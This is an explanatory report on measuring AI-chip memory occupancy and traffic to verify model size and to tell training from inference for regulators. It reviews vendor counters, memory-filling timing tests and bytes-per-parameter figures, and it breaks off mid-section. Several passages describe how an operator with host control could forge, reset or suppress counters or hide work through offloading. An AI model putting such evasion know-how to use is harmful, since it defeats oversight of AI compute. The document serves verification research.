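# High-bandwidth memory traffic and occupancy as signals of AI model size and training

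## What memory readings might tell a regulator

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the stacked memory beside the processor of an AI chip. It holds the data the chip is working on, including the numbers that make up an AI model. Someone with access to the right counters can measure HBM occupancy and traffic without seeing the data itself. Occupancy is the number of bytes in use at a given moment. Traffic is the number of bytes the processor reads from HBM and writes to it over a period. Software often reserves memory before using it, so an occupancy figure can include all reserved bytes or only those that hold live data, and the two figures can differ considerably.

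Memory readings matter for AI regulation and possible treaties because a regulator or treaty inspector may need to know what a data centre is doing, while the company or government running it has reasons not to hand over its models, data and code. Here, the operator is the party that runs the chips, and the verifier is the party that checks on the operator. The verifier wants to know how large a model is and whether the operator is training it or only running it.

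### Training and inference

A language model is a long series of calculations that use parameters, which are numbers learned from data. N is the number of parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, has 175 billion. A model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are fragments often a little shorter than a word.

Training finds good values for a model's parameters by repeating a cycle called the training step many times. Each step starts with the forward pass, in which the chip runs a batch of text through the model's layers and measures how far the model's predictions were from the actual next tokens. Every layer produces intermediate results, called activations, which the chip keeps for the backward pass. In the backward pass, the chip works back through the layers and calculates a gradient for each trained parameter, a number giving the direction and size of the change that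 would reduce the error. The chip then uses the gradients to update the parameters. Large models usually train with an optimizer such as Adam, which keeps two running averages for each parameter between updates. These averages are called the optimizer state. If a step's data doesn't fit in memory, the operator splits it into micro-batches, runs them one after another, and updates the parameters once at the end.

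Inference means running the model without updating it. It needs only the forward pass, so there are no gradients or optimizer state, and the chip can discard activations almost as soon as it has used them. In a language model, inference has a prefill phase, which reads the prompt many tokens at a time, and a decode phase, which writes the answer one token at a time. To avoid repeating work, the chip stores attention data for the text so far in a key-value cache. The cache grows with the length of the text and the number of users the chip is serving.

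Training and inference therefore store different data in the same memory and read it with different timing, which is why a regulator might be able to use memory readings to tell them apart.

### A limited store beside the processor

SRAM, the memory on the processor itself, is extremely fast but takes up too much room to hold a large model. Ordinary DDR memory is cheap and dense but too slow for large models. HBM falls between the two. It stacks memory chips vertically and connects them through very wide data paths, as SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* explains. It is also expensive and scarce. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, found that AI chips consumed over 90% of all HBM production in 2025.

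The table gives figures for three Nvidia chips in data centres in 2026. The H100's capacity and the H200's 76% increase over it match the figures Epoch AI uses in its shipment estimates. The bandwidths come from Nvidia's specifications. The last two columns are calculated by division.

| Chip | HBM capacity | HBM bandwidth | Time to read all of it once | Parameters that fit at 2 bytes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
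| H100 (SXM) | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 24 ms | 40 billion |
| H200 (SXM) | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 29 ms | 70 billion |
| B200 | 180 GB | 8 TB/s | 23 ms | 90 billion |

Models are commonly run with two bytes per parameter. At that size, GPT-3 takes up 350 GB, so an operator needs at least five H100s to hold it. Splitting a model or its training state across chips is called sharding and is normal for large models, so one chip's memory usually holds only part of the model.

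Bandwidth can also limit a chip, because chips do arithmetic far faster than they can fetch numbers from memory. Whether it does depends on the arithmetic intensity of the work, which is the number of arithmetic operations performed for each byte of memory traffic. Decoding does little arithmetic per byte, and Epoch AI notes that memory bandwidth is frequently the bottleneck for inference. Training does more arithmetic per byte because it reuses each number it fetches for many tokens at once. Occupancy and traffic can therefore provide different information, and a verifier would want both.

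### Why model size and training matter to the law

Most rules for advanced AI are based on the amount of arithmetic used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. That threshold still appears in the European Commission's *Article 51* as consolidated on 27 July 2026, days after the Official Journal published the European Union's amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The United States also had reporting requirements under Executive Order 14110, until another order revoked it in January 2025.

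In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the computer scientist Ansari (2026) reviewed the EU, US and UK approaches and found that they all relied on self-reported compute, and that no jurisdiction had an independent technical way to check it.

A verifier would first have to separate training from inference, since only training counts toward the threshold. A company that answers questions for millions of users may use an enormous number of FLOP without training anything, so a verifier who added up all of its chip-hours would wrongly conclude that it had carried out a large training run.

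Model size comes in through a standard approximation for the compute of a training run, which Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI set out in their 2020 work on scaling laws:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter per token. The forward pass uses about 2, one for a multiplication and one for an addition. The backward pass uses about 4, because the chip has to compute the gradient for the parameters and also carry the error back to the previous layer.

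For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion training tokens, the formula gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) gives an estimate of 3.14 × 10^23. A verifier who knew only the training compute C and the parameter count N could calculate the number of training tokens as D = C / 6N. Using the published estimate for C, this gives 299 billion tokens, and the verifier would not need to see any of the training data.

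In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, N in the formula is the number of active parameters, but the memory has to hold all the parameters. If a tenth of them are active and the verifier uses the total for N, the estimate of D will be ten times too low.

European law also refers to parameter count directly. Besides the automatic presumption, Article 51 lets the European Commission designate a model as posing systemic risk based on criteria in Annex XIII. In the Act as adopted in 2024, the annex lists the number of parameters first, then the quality or size of the data set, "for example measured through tokens", and then training compute. These are in effect N, D and C, so a regulator with reliable figures for two could test an operator's claim about the third. The annex also accepts indirect evidence of compute, such as estimated training time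 or energy use. No particular value of N triggers designation, which Recital 111 describes as an overall assessment of the criteria.

*Recital 98 Model determination based on parameters* contains the Act's only figure for N that has drawn much notice. Under it, models with "at least a billion of parameters", trained on large amounts of data using self-supervision, should count as displaying significant generality. Recitals guide the reading of a law but impose no duties themselves. A memory reading would also be of little use in applying this threshold, because a billion parameters at two bytes each fill 2 GB, a fortieth of one H100's memory. Parameter count is more useful for estimating D and for checking whether the model on the chips is the one the operator declared.

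### From weight snapshots to inference-only verification

The idea of looking for evidence of training in HBM goes back at least to Shavit's 2023 proposal, written at Harvard with arms control in mind. It would use copies of the model's weights, or parameters, rather than byte counts. Firmware on each chip would interrupt the work at random moments and copy the weights from HBM to storage on the host computer. It would also keep a hash of the copy, a short fingerprint that practically no other data would match. The operator would keep a transcript of each training run, containing the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. An inspector could later take a sample of chips, read the hashes, ask for the matching weights and check whether the transcript would have produced them. The timing must be random because an operator who knew when the next snapshot was due could have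 other data in place.

Shavit also worked out how many chips inspectors would have to sample. Suppose an operator owns 100,000 H100-level chips, and each saves a snapshot every ten days on average. To have a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP within 30 days, inspectors would need to examine about 770 chips a year. For a run the size of GPT-3's, they would need to examine over 24,000 a year. Such sampling suits very large runs but quickly becomes impractical as runs get smaller.

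The proposal left two gaps, both close to what a verifier would want to learn from a memory counter. First, Shavit saw no straightforward way to tell whether a chip was training a neural network or doing unrelated work such as climate modelling, and concluded that some chips would have to be exempt until there was one. Second, a single shard of weights does not show how many other shards make up the model, so even a complete copy of one chip's weights leaves N unknown.

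Occupancy and traffic readings contain much less information than a snapshot. They are easier for an operator to accept because a byte count reveals no weights. But the verifier has nothing to match against a transcript, so the readings can't provide the kind of proof Shavit wanted.

A year later, in *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) turned from new firmware to records that cloud companies already keep for billing and maintenance. They argued that these records, most of them not confidential, could show a workload's type, such as large-scale training or inference, and how much compute it had used. They did not include parameter count. According to Ansari's summary of the work, the method for classifying workloads uses memory bandwidth as one signal, along with power draw, network traffic and processor use. Heim and colleagues thought that finer details, such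 as the type of training data, could not be determined without access to the customer's code and data, and they listed robustness to evasion among the unsolved problems.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda by more than thirty specialists, lists "Classification of Workloads" and "Verification of Compute Workloads" as separate problems. Classification means identifying what kind of work a chip is doing, while verification means checking a claim about that work made by someone who may be trying to mislead. The distinction is useful because a method that does well on cooperative customers can still fail at verification.

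By late 2026, the claim that chips were being used only for inference was getting particular attention. *AI Verification is needed*, from Amodo, a company working on verification tools, gives as an example of what operators should be able to prove that certain compute "is only being used for inference and not training". In *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, posted on 1 December, Lui (2026) reported growing interest in tackling this before the verification of training. Inference-only verification would establish that monitored chips only run permitted models, and could support a coordinated pause on training. Checking that training stays within agreed limits is arguably harder, in Lui's view, but it would let some training continue. Lui worries about staking most of the field's technical and political efforts on the inference-only approach.

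Most forms of the practical work do not involve memory. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes cryptographic proofs that a particular model produced a particular response. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, monitored the electric current that a chip draws. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that companies report how they divide their compute between uses such as AI research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. None of this is a finished system. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a survey by a self-described non-expert, judged the technical tools not ready to deploy. According to the survey, a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres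 down.

Detecting training may also not be enough. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that capability increasingly comes from what happens after training, such as letting a model do more computation on each question. If that continues, knowing that a data centre only runs inference will be less reassuring. It would still settle whether current thresholds apply, since those concern training.

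### From bytes to parameters

Kimpson's setup is a good model of how memory readings would work in practice. The operator declares its work, and a verifier who does not trust the declaration checks that the operator is doing nothing else. The verifier only needs to check whether the readings fit the declared model doing the declared work, without estimating N from scratch.

Estimating a model's parameter count from memory occupancy requires knowing the number of bytes per parameter. If a counter on one H100 shows 64 GB of live data, then at 2 bytes per parameter, which is plausible for inference with a small cache, the chip holds 32 billion parameters. Training also needs room for gradients, optimizer state and activations. If that brings the total to 16 bytes per parameter, the same 64 GB corresponds to 4 billion parameters. But if the chip is one of eight that evenly split the memory for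 training a single model, the model has 32 billion parameters.

The operator chooses nearly everything that separates these cases: the number format, the optimizer, the size of the micro-batches, how many users share a chip and how many chips share a model. Two common techniques lower the reading during training. Offloading keeps part of the training state in the host computer's memory or on disk, and activation recomputation discards activations and recalculates them during the backward pass. Engineers use both to cut costs, so neither is a sign of cheating.

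The verifier's estimate of N and its judgment of whether the chip is training also depend on each other. To turn occupancy into N, the verifier must choose a value for bytes per parameter, which depends on whether the chip is training. But to judge from occupancy whether the chip is training, it must compare the reading with the memory that inference alone would need, which depends on N. The verifier therefore needs information from outside the reading, and the most readily available source is the operator's own declaration.

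## What the memory counters on a chip measure

"Memory use" can mean four things, and chip makers give them confusingly similar names. It can refer to reserved capacity, live data, the number of bytes moved, or the share of time that the memory interface is busy. The first two are kinds of occupancy, and the last two are measures of traffic.

Suppose an H100 uses vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, to run a model with a billion parameters for a single user. The parameters take up 2 GB. vLLM has long reserved about 90% of the chip's memory by default, or 72 GB, most of it for a key-value cache that one user will barely fill. If the chip generates 100 tokens a second and reads every parameter for each token, it moves about 200 GB a second, or 6% of its maximum memory bandwidth. An honest operator could report this chip's memory use as 72 GB, a little over 2 GB, 200 GB per second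 or 6%.

### Counters for capacity

The usual way to check memory use on an Nvidia GPU (graphics processing unit, the type of AI chip that Nvidia and AMD make) is through NVML, Nvidia's management library. Nvidia's *nvmlMemory_t Struct Reference* (2025) defines used memory as the sum of "reserved" and "allocated" memory. A newer version, *nvmlMemory_v2_t*, lists reserved memory separately and defines it as memory that the driver or firmware keeps for the system. Memory that a program such as vLLM has claimed counts as allocated even if it holds no data, so in the example NVML would show slightly more than 72 GB.

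AMD and Google offer similar figures. AMD's *List of Available Metrics* includes used VRAM (another name for the memory beside a GPU's processor) in megabytes. Google Cloud's *TPU Monitoring Library* gives HBM usage in bytes for TPUs, Google's AI chips, over five-second periods by default. Google Cloud does not specify whether this includes memory that a program has reserved but not used.

Software reserves more memory than it needs because requesting memory from the driver takes time. When a program frees memory, PyTorch, the most widely used software for building and training models, keeps it for later use instead of returning it to the driver. JAX, Google's counterpart to PyTorch, has long reserved 75% of a GPU's memory by default when a program runs its first operation. Operators can change these settings, and many have practical reasons to.

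A verifier who assumed the 72 GB in the example was all model parameters, at two bytes each, would estimate 36 billion parameters, 36 times the actual number. PyTorch's pool also hides how live data changes during training. In every step, live data grows in the forward pass as activations accumulate, then shrinks in the backward pass as the chip finishes with them. The pool stays near its largest size throughout, so NVML shows an almost flat line. The reserved figure still gives an upper limit on live data, so a chip with 10 GB reserved can't be holding 20 GB of live data.

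No hardware counter in the vendors' documentation measures live data. PyTorch can distinguish the bytes its data occupies from the bytes in its pool, but this count comes from inside the operator's own program, and it includes data that the program has not yet released, even if the program will never use it again. Function names can also be misleading. PyTorch's *torch.cuda.memory_usage* returns the percentage of time that the chip spent reading or writing memory, not how much of the memory's capacity is in use.

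### Counters for traffic

PyTorch takes that percentage from NVML, where it is called memory utilization. Nvidia's *nvmlUtilization_t* gives a sample period of between a sixth of a second and one second, depending on the chip. An idle chip with full memory would have a memory utilization of zero. The percentage also doesn't measure how much data moved, so a high percentage need not mean a high number of bytes. However, NVML readings are easy to collect, and researchers have trained a classifier on them to tell training from inference.

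Nvidia's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) has a more precise measure called DRAM-active, named for DRAM, the type of memory used in HBM. Nvidia's *Profiling* defines DRAM-active as the fraction of clock cycles in which data moved to or from the chip's memory. The theoretical maximum is 1, but chips reach at most about 0.8 in practice. Multiplying the value by peak bandwidth gives a rough byte rate. On an H100, with a peak of 3.35 TB/s, a reading of 0.4 corresponds to about 1.3 TB/s.

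DRAM-active is an average over one second by default, or over a tenth of a second at the shortest setting. A one-second reading of 0.2 could come from steady, light traffic or from a quarter of a second at the practical maximum followed by no traffic. An H100 can read its entire memory in 24 ms, so one default sample can cover about 40 complete reads without showing any pattern within them.

Collecting DRAM-active requires administrator rights, and an administrator can also pause collection, in which case DCGM returns blank values. A verifier would notice the gap but could not treat it as proof of cheating, because the administrator might have paused collection for an innocent reason, such as running Nvidia's developer tools, which need the same counters.

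Engineers get actual byte counts on Nvidia chips by using a profiler, a tool for studying a program's performance. Nvidia's profiler, Nsight Compute, counts the 32-byte blocks that travel between the chip and its memory and multiplies by 32. It does this for one kernel (a small program that the chip runs as a unit) or for a chosen stretch of work. Continuous monitoring would need the profiler to sample at regular intervals, but it can't show byte counts when it samples that way, according to a reply in *How to measure the number of HBM bytes read/written for a kernel?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum.

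Profiling also interferes with the workload being measured. According to Nvidia's *Profiling Guide*, the profiler inserts its own code into the application and by default runs kernels one at a time. Reading the hardware counters adds very little overhead, but the chip can record only a few at once. If the user requests more, the profiler saves the memory that the kernel can access, runs the kernel again and restores the memory between runs. This overhead is a problem for Wave, a proposal for checking AI workloads through such counters.

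AMD's counters come closer to raw totals. *MI300 and MI200 series performance counters and metrics* (AMD, 2026) lists separate counts of read and write requests to HBM. Each request can be for 32 or 64 bytes, so a million requests could total anywhere from 32 to 64 MB. Two derived metrics, FetchSize and WriteSize, give the totals in kilobytes. AMD describes its validation of all these counters and metrics as preliminary, which would matter if a regulator wanted to base a legal finding on them.

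Google Cloud's *Monitor TPUs* defines a TPU's memory bandwidth utilization as the bandwidth used in a sample period divided by the maximum. Multiplying this by the chip's peak bandwidth gives the byte rate. Google's *Advanced TPU Optimization with XProf* (2026) describes a profiler that turns raw hardware counters into a similar percentage for HBM.

| Quantity | Nvidia | AMD | Google TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
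| Capacity reserved by software | NVML used memory | Used VRAM | HBM capacity usage (may exclude empty reservations) |
| Capacity holding live data | No hardware counter | No hardware counter | No hardware counter |
| Bytes moved | Nsight Compute DRAM bytes read and written | FetchSize and WriteSize | Calculated from bandwidth utilization |
| Share of time or bandwidth in use | NVML memory utilization; DCGM DRAM-active | Memory engine usage | Memory bandwidth utilization |

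### Traffic that stays on the chip

A processor keeps recently used data in caches, which are small, fast memories on the chip. On Nvidia GPUs, every request for HBM first goes through a shared cache called L2. If the data is already in L2, the request never reaches the memory controller, the circuit that operates the HBM, and the HBM counter doesn't record it. If a kernel reads the same 10 MB a hundred times and the data stays in the cache, the processor receives 1 GB but the HBM counter may show only 10 MB.

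An Nvidia demonstration probably shows an extreme case. An A100, the predecessor of the H100, multiplied matrices at about 253 trillion FLOP per second. Its matrix circuits were active in about 93% of cycles, yet DRAM-active stayed at 0.000. Given the A100's peak bandwidth of 1.56 TB/s, that reading corresponds to less than 0.8 GB of traffic per second. Nvidia does not explain the zeros. Most likely, the test reused matrices small enough to stay on the chip, though DCGM can also return zeros when it collects incompatible metrics too frequently. A verifier who saw only HBM traffic would have mistaken this heavily used chip for an idle one.

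Current GPUs can't hold a large language model in cache. An H100's L2 cache holds 50 MB, and even a model with one billion parameters takes up 2 GB at two bytes per parameter, which is 40 times as much. The chip therefore has to read most of the parameters from HBM on each pass through the model. The cache has more effect on traffic from activations and other small pieces of data that the chip soon reuses.

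HBM counters can also record more traffic than a calculation on paper predicts. In *How to compute dram__bytes_read.sum & dram__bytes_read.sum*, another thread on Nvidia's forum, a user multiplied a 32,768 × 2,048 matrix by a 2,048 × 32,768 one. At two bytes per number, the inputs total 0.27 GB and the output is 2.15 GB. The profiler recorded 2.14 GB of writes, which fits the output, but 2.43 GB of reads, nine times the size of the inputs. A reply said the hardware count includes overheads such as rereading the same data, but the thread doesn't establish which overhead caused the extra reads. A verifier who predicts traffic from a model's dimensions should expect similar errors, whose size will depend on how the operator's software divides up the work.

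A counter's location also affects what it measures. AMD's *L2 cache (TCC)* defines some bandwidth figures at the point where L2 meets the Infinity Fabric, the network that connects the parts of the chip. On the MI300X, another cache of 256 MB lies between that network and the HBM, so some of the traffic that AMD counts as it leaves L2 may never reach the HBM.

### Where a trusted counter could sit

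Chip makers built these counters for engineers who want to speed up their own programs and have no reason to falsify the results. A verifier needs readings that the operator can't alter, and the ways to get readings differ in what they can record and how hard they are to tamper with.

The driver and other software on the host computer are the easiest place to start, because NVML and DCGM already run there. The driver can also track how much memory each program has reserved. But the operator controls the host, and Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, point out that someone with full control of the host can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters. Even the H100, they note, has no sealed log. They also don't think Nvidia's confidential computing mode, which protects data and checks that approved software is running, is enough against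 a well-resourced operator. Other researchers have broken it at low cost, and Nvidia considers advanced physical attacks outside the mode's scope.

Cloud providers could take the readings instead, which would fit the proposal by Heim and colleagues to use providers' records, but what they can read depends on the chip. According to AMD, when a provider divides one of its GPUs among several customers' virtual machines, the provider's control software can read how busy the memory is but not how much of it is in use. On TPUs, Google's monitoring agent runs inside the customer's virtual machine. According to *Stop Training Blind*, a post on Google's developer forum, the agent gets the amount of HBM in use from the software running the workload but reads bandwidth utilization from the device itself. In both cases, measuring traffic depends less on the customer's cooperation than measuring occupancy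 does.

A counter in the memory controller would be harder to reach. It would cover all traffic between L2 and HBM, including data that the chip's copy engines move to and from the host. Nvidia warns engineers that they can't separate these copies from the processor's own traffic. This makes kernels harder to tune, but a verifier would want the copies included because they may be part of offloading. The controller has no information about which memory a program has reserved. It could in principle record which addresses the chip used over some period, which would give a minimum for live data, but none of the vendor counters above does this. The verifier would also have to trust the chip maker's design and firmware, and Nvidia's firmware is not open to inspection.

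*Guaranteeable Memory*, Petrie's poster for a 2025 workshop on technical AI governance, proposes moving the monitoring off the main processor. An open-source "guarantee chiplet", a small separate chip, would go underneath each HBM stack, where it could observe memory traffic directly. It could then attest to what the main processor was doing, for example by taking snapshots of memory, recording the processor's instructions, or checking random samples of the calculations and data transfers that an operator claims to have made. Snapshots would provide the kind of evidence Shavit wanted from firmware, without anyone having to trust the processor that runs the firmware.

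Petrie expects the design to work with chips from several makers because they all follow the same HBM standard. The chiplet would also be physically hard to remove or bypass because it sits under the memory stack. It would still miss any work that stays in the processor's caches. An H100 has five active stacks, so the verifier would need to combine evidence from all five. The larger obstacle is that the chiplet is a proposal for future hardware and would not cover the millions of AI chips already in use. It would also have access to the contents of memory, so operators would want firm guarantees about what information it sends out.

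### Testing memory without trusting the counters

Monfared and colleagues designed a different approach for existing chips and for an operator who may have tampered with both the host and the GPU. The verifier fills a large part of the HBM with its own data and later checks that the data is still there, rather than querying how much memory is in use.

Before the test, the verifier places a block of random data in the GPU's memory. Random data can't be compressed, so it takes up its full size. The verifier then waits for a random time and sends the GPU fresh random numbers. The GPU has to combine these with the stored block using Argon2id, a function originally designed to protect passwords that uses a lot of memory. Each step determines which data the next step needs, so the GPU can't work out the result in advance. The GPU returns a short result, and the verifier checks both the result and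 how long it took.

If the operator has moved the block to the host's memory to make room for something else, the GPU has to fetch it through PCIe, the much slower connection between the chip and the host. The extra time is roughly

ΔT ≈ S / B

where S is the amount of data that has to cross the connection and B is the connection's bandwidth. An H100's PCIe link can carry about 64 GB/s in each direction, which gives some 16 ms for every gigabyte.

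Monfared and colleagues ran 550 tests on an H100 with a 60 GB block and found a gap of more than 350 ms between response times for a block in HBM and one in host memory. The two were easy to tell apart, even when the test ran over a network. They then ran language models of different sizes on the same chip. The largest, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-72B, needed more memory than was available, so part of the verifier's block spilled into host memory and the responses became visibly slower.

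The test limits what else the chip can hold. An H100 has 80 GB, so a 60 GB block leaves 20 GB, enough for at most 10 billion parameters at two bytes each. This limit is in some ways better evidence than a reading of used memory, since it covers everything on the chip and does not depend on accurate software reports. But the test can't show what is in the remaining 20 GB, or whether the chip is using that space for training.

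The test's main drawback is the memory it occupies. In a ten-minute trial with a challenge about once a minute, it used almost no extra power and barely slowed a language model running alongside it. That result applies to models that fit in the remaining memory. A company serving many users would want the three quarters of each chip's memory that the test occupies for key-value caches. The method seems better suited to chips that are supposed to be idle, for example during an agreed pause, when the verifier could fill nearly all of the memory with little disruption.

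The test's reliability in practice is still unclear. Monfared and colleagues set no formal threshold for a suspicious delay and measured no rates of false alarms or missed violations. The delay was easy to detect when the whole block had moved. If only one gigabyte had moved, the formula predicts a delay of 16 ms, which ordinary variation in response times might hide. The researchers also proposed a check based on tiny rounding differences between GPU models, which would reveal that a different type of chip had answered the challenge. Because another chip of the same type would pass this check, a verifier would need to account for every such chip at a site.

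The same work includes three other tests, which have the GPU solve a puzzle and measure how much other workloads slow it down. One of these tests relies heavily on memory. On a T4, a small Nvidia GPU, it took longer alongside a model using 9 GB than alongside one using 2 GB. This is only weak evidence about size, because the larger model also competed for the processor, and the T4 uses a different type of memory from HBM. Of the four tests, only the one that fills the memory gives a figure in bytes for how much an operator could be hiding. The size of the largest model that could be in training within those bytes depends on how much memory training needs per parameter.

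## How much memory training needs for each parameter

The 20 GB that the memory-filling test leaves free on an H100 is enough to run a model with 10 billion parameters, but not to train one. In *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019) found that the memory used by training steps for language, speech and image models grew roughly in proportion to both the number of parameters and the batch size (the amount of data the chip handles at once).

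A verifier has to treat activation memory separately from the memory used by gradients and optimizer state. Gradients and optimizer state take up a fixed number of bytes for each trained parameter, but activation memory depends heavily on how much text the chip processes at once, which the operator can change without changing the model.

### Sixteen bytes per parameter

Large models usually train in mixed precision. The chip does most of its arithmetic on 16-bit (two-byte) numbers and uses 32-bit (four-byte) numbers for the steps where rounding errors would build up. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari et al., 2019), a Microsoft project on fitting large models into memory, adds up the memory this requires with the Adam optimizer.

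| Item | Format | Bytes per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Working copy of the parameter | 16-bit | 2 |
| Gradient | 16-bit | 2 |
| Full-precision copy of the parameter | 32-bit | 4 |
| Running average of the gradient | 32-bit | 4 |
| Running average of the squared gradient | 32-bit | 4 |
| Total | | 16 |

Training keeps a full-precision copy of each parameter because updates are often too small to change a 16-bit number. In BF16, the most common 16-bit format for training, the next number above 1 is about 1.008. If a parameter equals 1 and the optimizer tries to add 0.0001, the result rounds back to 1, and the parameter could stay there for thousands of steps. A 32-bit number can record changes about 65,000 times smaller. The chip therefore applies each update to the 32-bit copy, then makes a 16-bit working copy from it for the next step.

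The two running averages come from Adam's update rule. Leaving out minor corrections, for a parameter w with gradient g the rule is:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − ηm / (√v + ε)

m and v are the running averages. The constants β₁ and β₂, often 0.9 and 0.95, determine how slowly old gradients fade from these averages. η is the step size, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v gives smaller steps to parameters whose gradients have been large. Each step updates m and v from their previous values, so the operator has to keep both for the whole run, although the chip uses them only briefly at the end of each step.

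Rajbhandari and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, whose 1.5 billion parameters take up 3 GB at 16 bits but need at least 24 GB to train. At the same ratio, training a model with 70 billion parameters takes 1,120 GB, the full memory of 14 H100s. Holding that model for inference takes 140 GB at 16 bits, or 35 GB at 4 bits, a format many operators use to save memory. Training therefore needs 8 times as much memory as 16-bit inference and 32 times as much as 4-bit inference, before counting activations or a key-value cache.

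*SlideDP* (2026), which deals with training on a few chips, still uses the figure of 16 bytes and adds a term for activations. Other accounts of ordinary Adam training differ. *MegaTrain* (2026) gives a minimum of 12 bytes, or 840 GB for 70 billion parameters, because it leaves out the full-precision copy. Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) gives a formula that comes to 18 bytes when chips don't share the optimizer state, or 1,260 GB for the same number of parameters. That total matches a count with 32-bit gradients. An operator and a verifier could therefore both say "mixed-precision Adam" while one expects 50% more memory than the other, so a useful declaration would list each item and its format.

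These totals leave out some memory. Chips often gather gradients into one large temporary buffer before exchanging them. For GPT-2, Rajbhandari and colleagues put this buffer at 6 GB, or another 4 bytes per parameter. They also saw memory become fragmented, with free space scattered in pieces too small to use. In extreme cases, training ran out of memory with over 30% of it still free. Because of effects like these, a reading of reserved memory will probably overstate the model's size.

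### Activations depend on the text

Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, worked out how many bytes of activations a chip has to keep for each layer of a GPT-style model:

activation bytes per layer = sbh(34 + 5as/h)

In this formula, s is the number of tokens in each sequence, and b is the number of sequences in a micro-batch. The hidden dimension, h, is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token as it passes from layer to layer. The number of attention heads, a, is how many attention calculations each layer runs in parallel. Multiplying s, b and h gives the number of values needed to represent every token in the micro-batch once.

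The 34 is the sum of what the backward pass will need for each of those values, assuming 16-bit storage. A layer has an attention part, which lets tokens use information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately.

- The attention part stores 11 bytes: 2 for its input, 6 for the queries, keys and values that it calculates from the input, 2 for the input to its final multiplication, and 1 for a dropout mask. Dropout switches off random values during training, and the mask records which ones.
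- The feed-forward part expands each token's representation to four times its width and shrinks it again. It stores 19 bytes: 2 for its input, 8 for the expanded values before a nonlinear function, 8 for the values after it, and 1 for another dropout mask.
- Two normalization steps, which keep the values in a stable range, store 2 bytes each.

The constant changes with the design. Without those two dropout masks, for instance, it would be 32.

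The second term, 5as/h, comes from attention scores. Each head compares every token with every other token, which produces s² scores per sequence, and the chip stores 5 bytes for each score. In GPT-3, with 96 heads, sequences of 2,048 tokens and a hidden dimension of 12,288, the term comes to 80, more than twice the 34 for everything else. Korthikanti and colleagues found that discarding the scores and recalculating them when needed would save 70% of GPT-3's activation memory and add only 2.7% to the arithmetic. Most current software does this routinely. *Full-Stack FP4* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes how FlashAttention, the most common program for computing attention, works through the scores in small tiles without storing the full table.

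Suppose a model has 80 GPT-style layers and a hidden dimension of 8,192, and trains on one sequence of 8,192 tokens at a time. Without the attention-score term, its activations take up:

34 × 8,192 × 1 × 8,192 × 80 ≈ 183 GB

The same dimensions also give an approximate parameter count N, which *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) puts at about 12 times the number of layers times h², excluding the table that converts tokens into numbers. Here that is 64 billion, close to the 70 billion of the earlier example. The parameters, gradients and optimizer state together take 16 bytes per parameter, or 1,031 GB, and activations bring the total to about 1,213 GB, or 19 bytes per parameter. If the operator also stored the attention scores, a model like this with 64 heads would need 1,900 GB for activations alone.

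For the same model, the 183 GB changes in direct proportion to the amount of text processed at once. With a sequence of 2,048 tokens, it falls to 46 GB, and the total is less than 17 bytes per parameter. With 32,768 tokens, it rises to 730 GB, and the total is 27 bytes per parameter. Processing four of these longer sequences at once would raise the total to 61 bytes per parameter.

Changes of this kind happen within ordinary training runs. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) describes a model that trained on about 3 trillion tokens in sequences of 8,192, then switched to sequences of 32,768. The number of tokens in each training step stayed the same because the number of sequences fell from 768 to 192. But if each chip was handling one whole sequence at a time, its activation memory would have quadrupled at the switch, and a verifier could have wrongly attributed the increase to a larger model.

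The activation formula is also only an estimate. Rajbhandari and colleagues put GPT-2's activations at about 60 GB for 32 sequences of about a thousand tokens. The formula by Korthikanti and colleagues gives about 86 GB for the same case, even without attention scores. Both figures are more than double the 24 GB that GPT-2 needs for everything else. *A Primer on Matrix Subspace Optimization* (2026) explains that optimizer state takes up a substantial share of memory when batches are small, but activations can take up nearly all of it when batches are large.

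Nvidia's engineers found that activations would take up the most memory in training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model that has 685 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. With 256 GPUs, 16-bit numbers and no special measures to save memory, each GPU would need 199.5 GB, more than twice an H100's capacity. Activations would account for 131 GB of that. The total across all 256 GPUs is about 51 TB, or 75 bytes per parameter, partly because several GPUs hold copies of the same data. A verifier who assumed 16 bytes per parameter would estimate 3.2 trillion parameters, nearly five times the true number.

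In practice, an operator would reduce the memory used by activations until the job fits, most often by discarding some activations and recalculating them later. The operator chooses how far to go, so when a memory reading includes activations, the 16 bytes per parameter account for only part of it, and the verifier has no fixed rule for the rest.

### Shrinking the optimizer state

The part of the reading that depends on N is also changing. Adam's two averages take up 8 of the 16 bytes for each parameter, so engineers who want to save memory often start with those.

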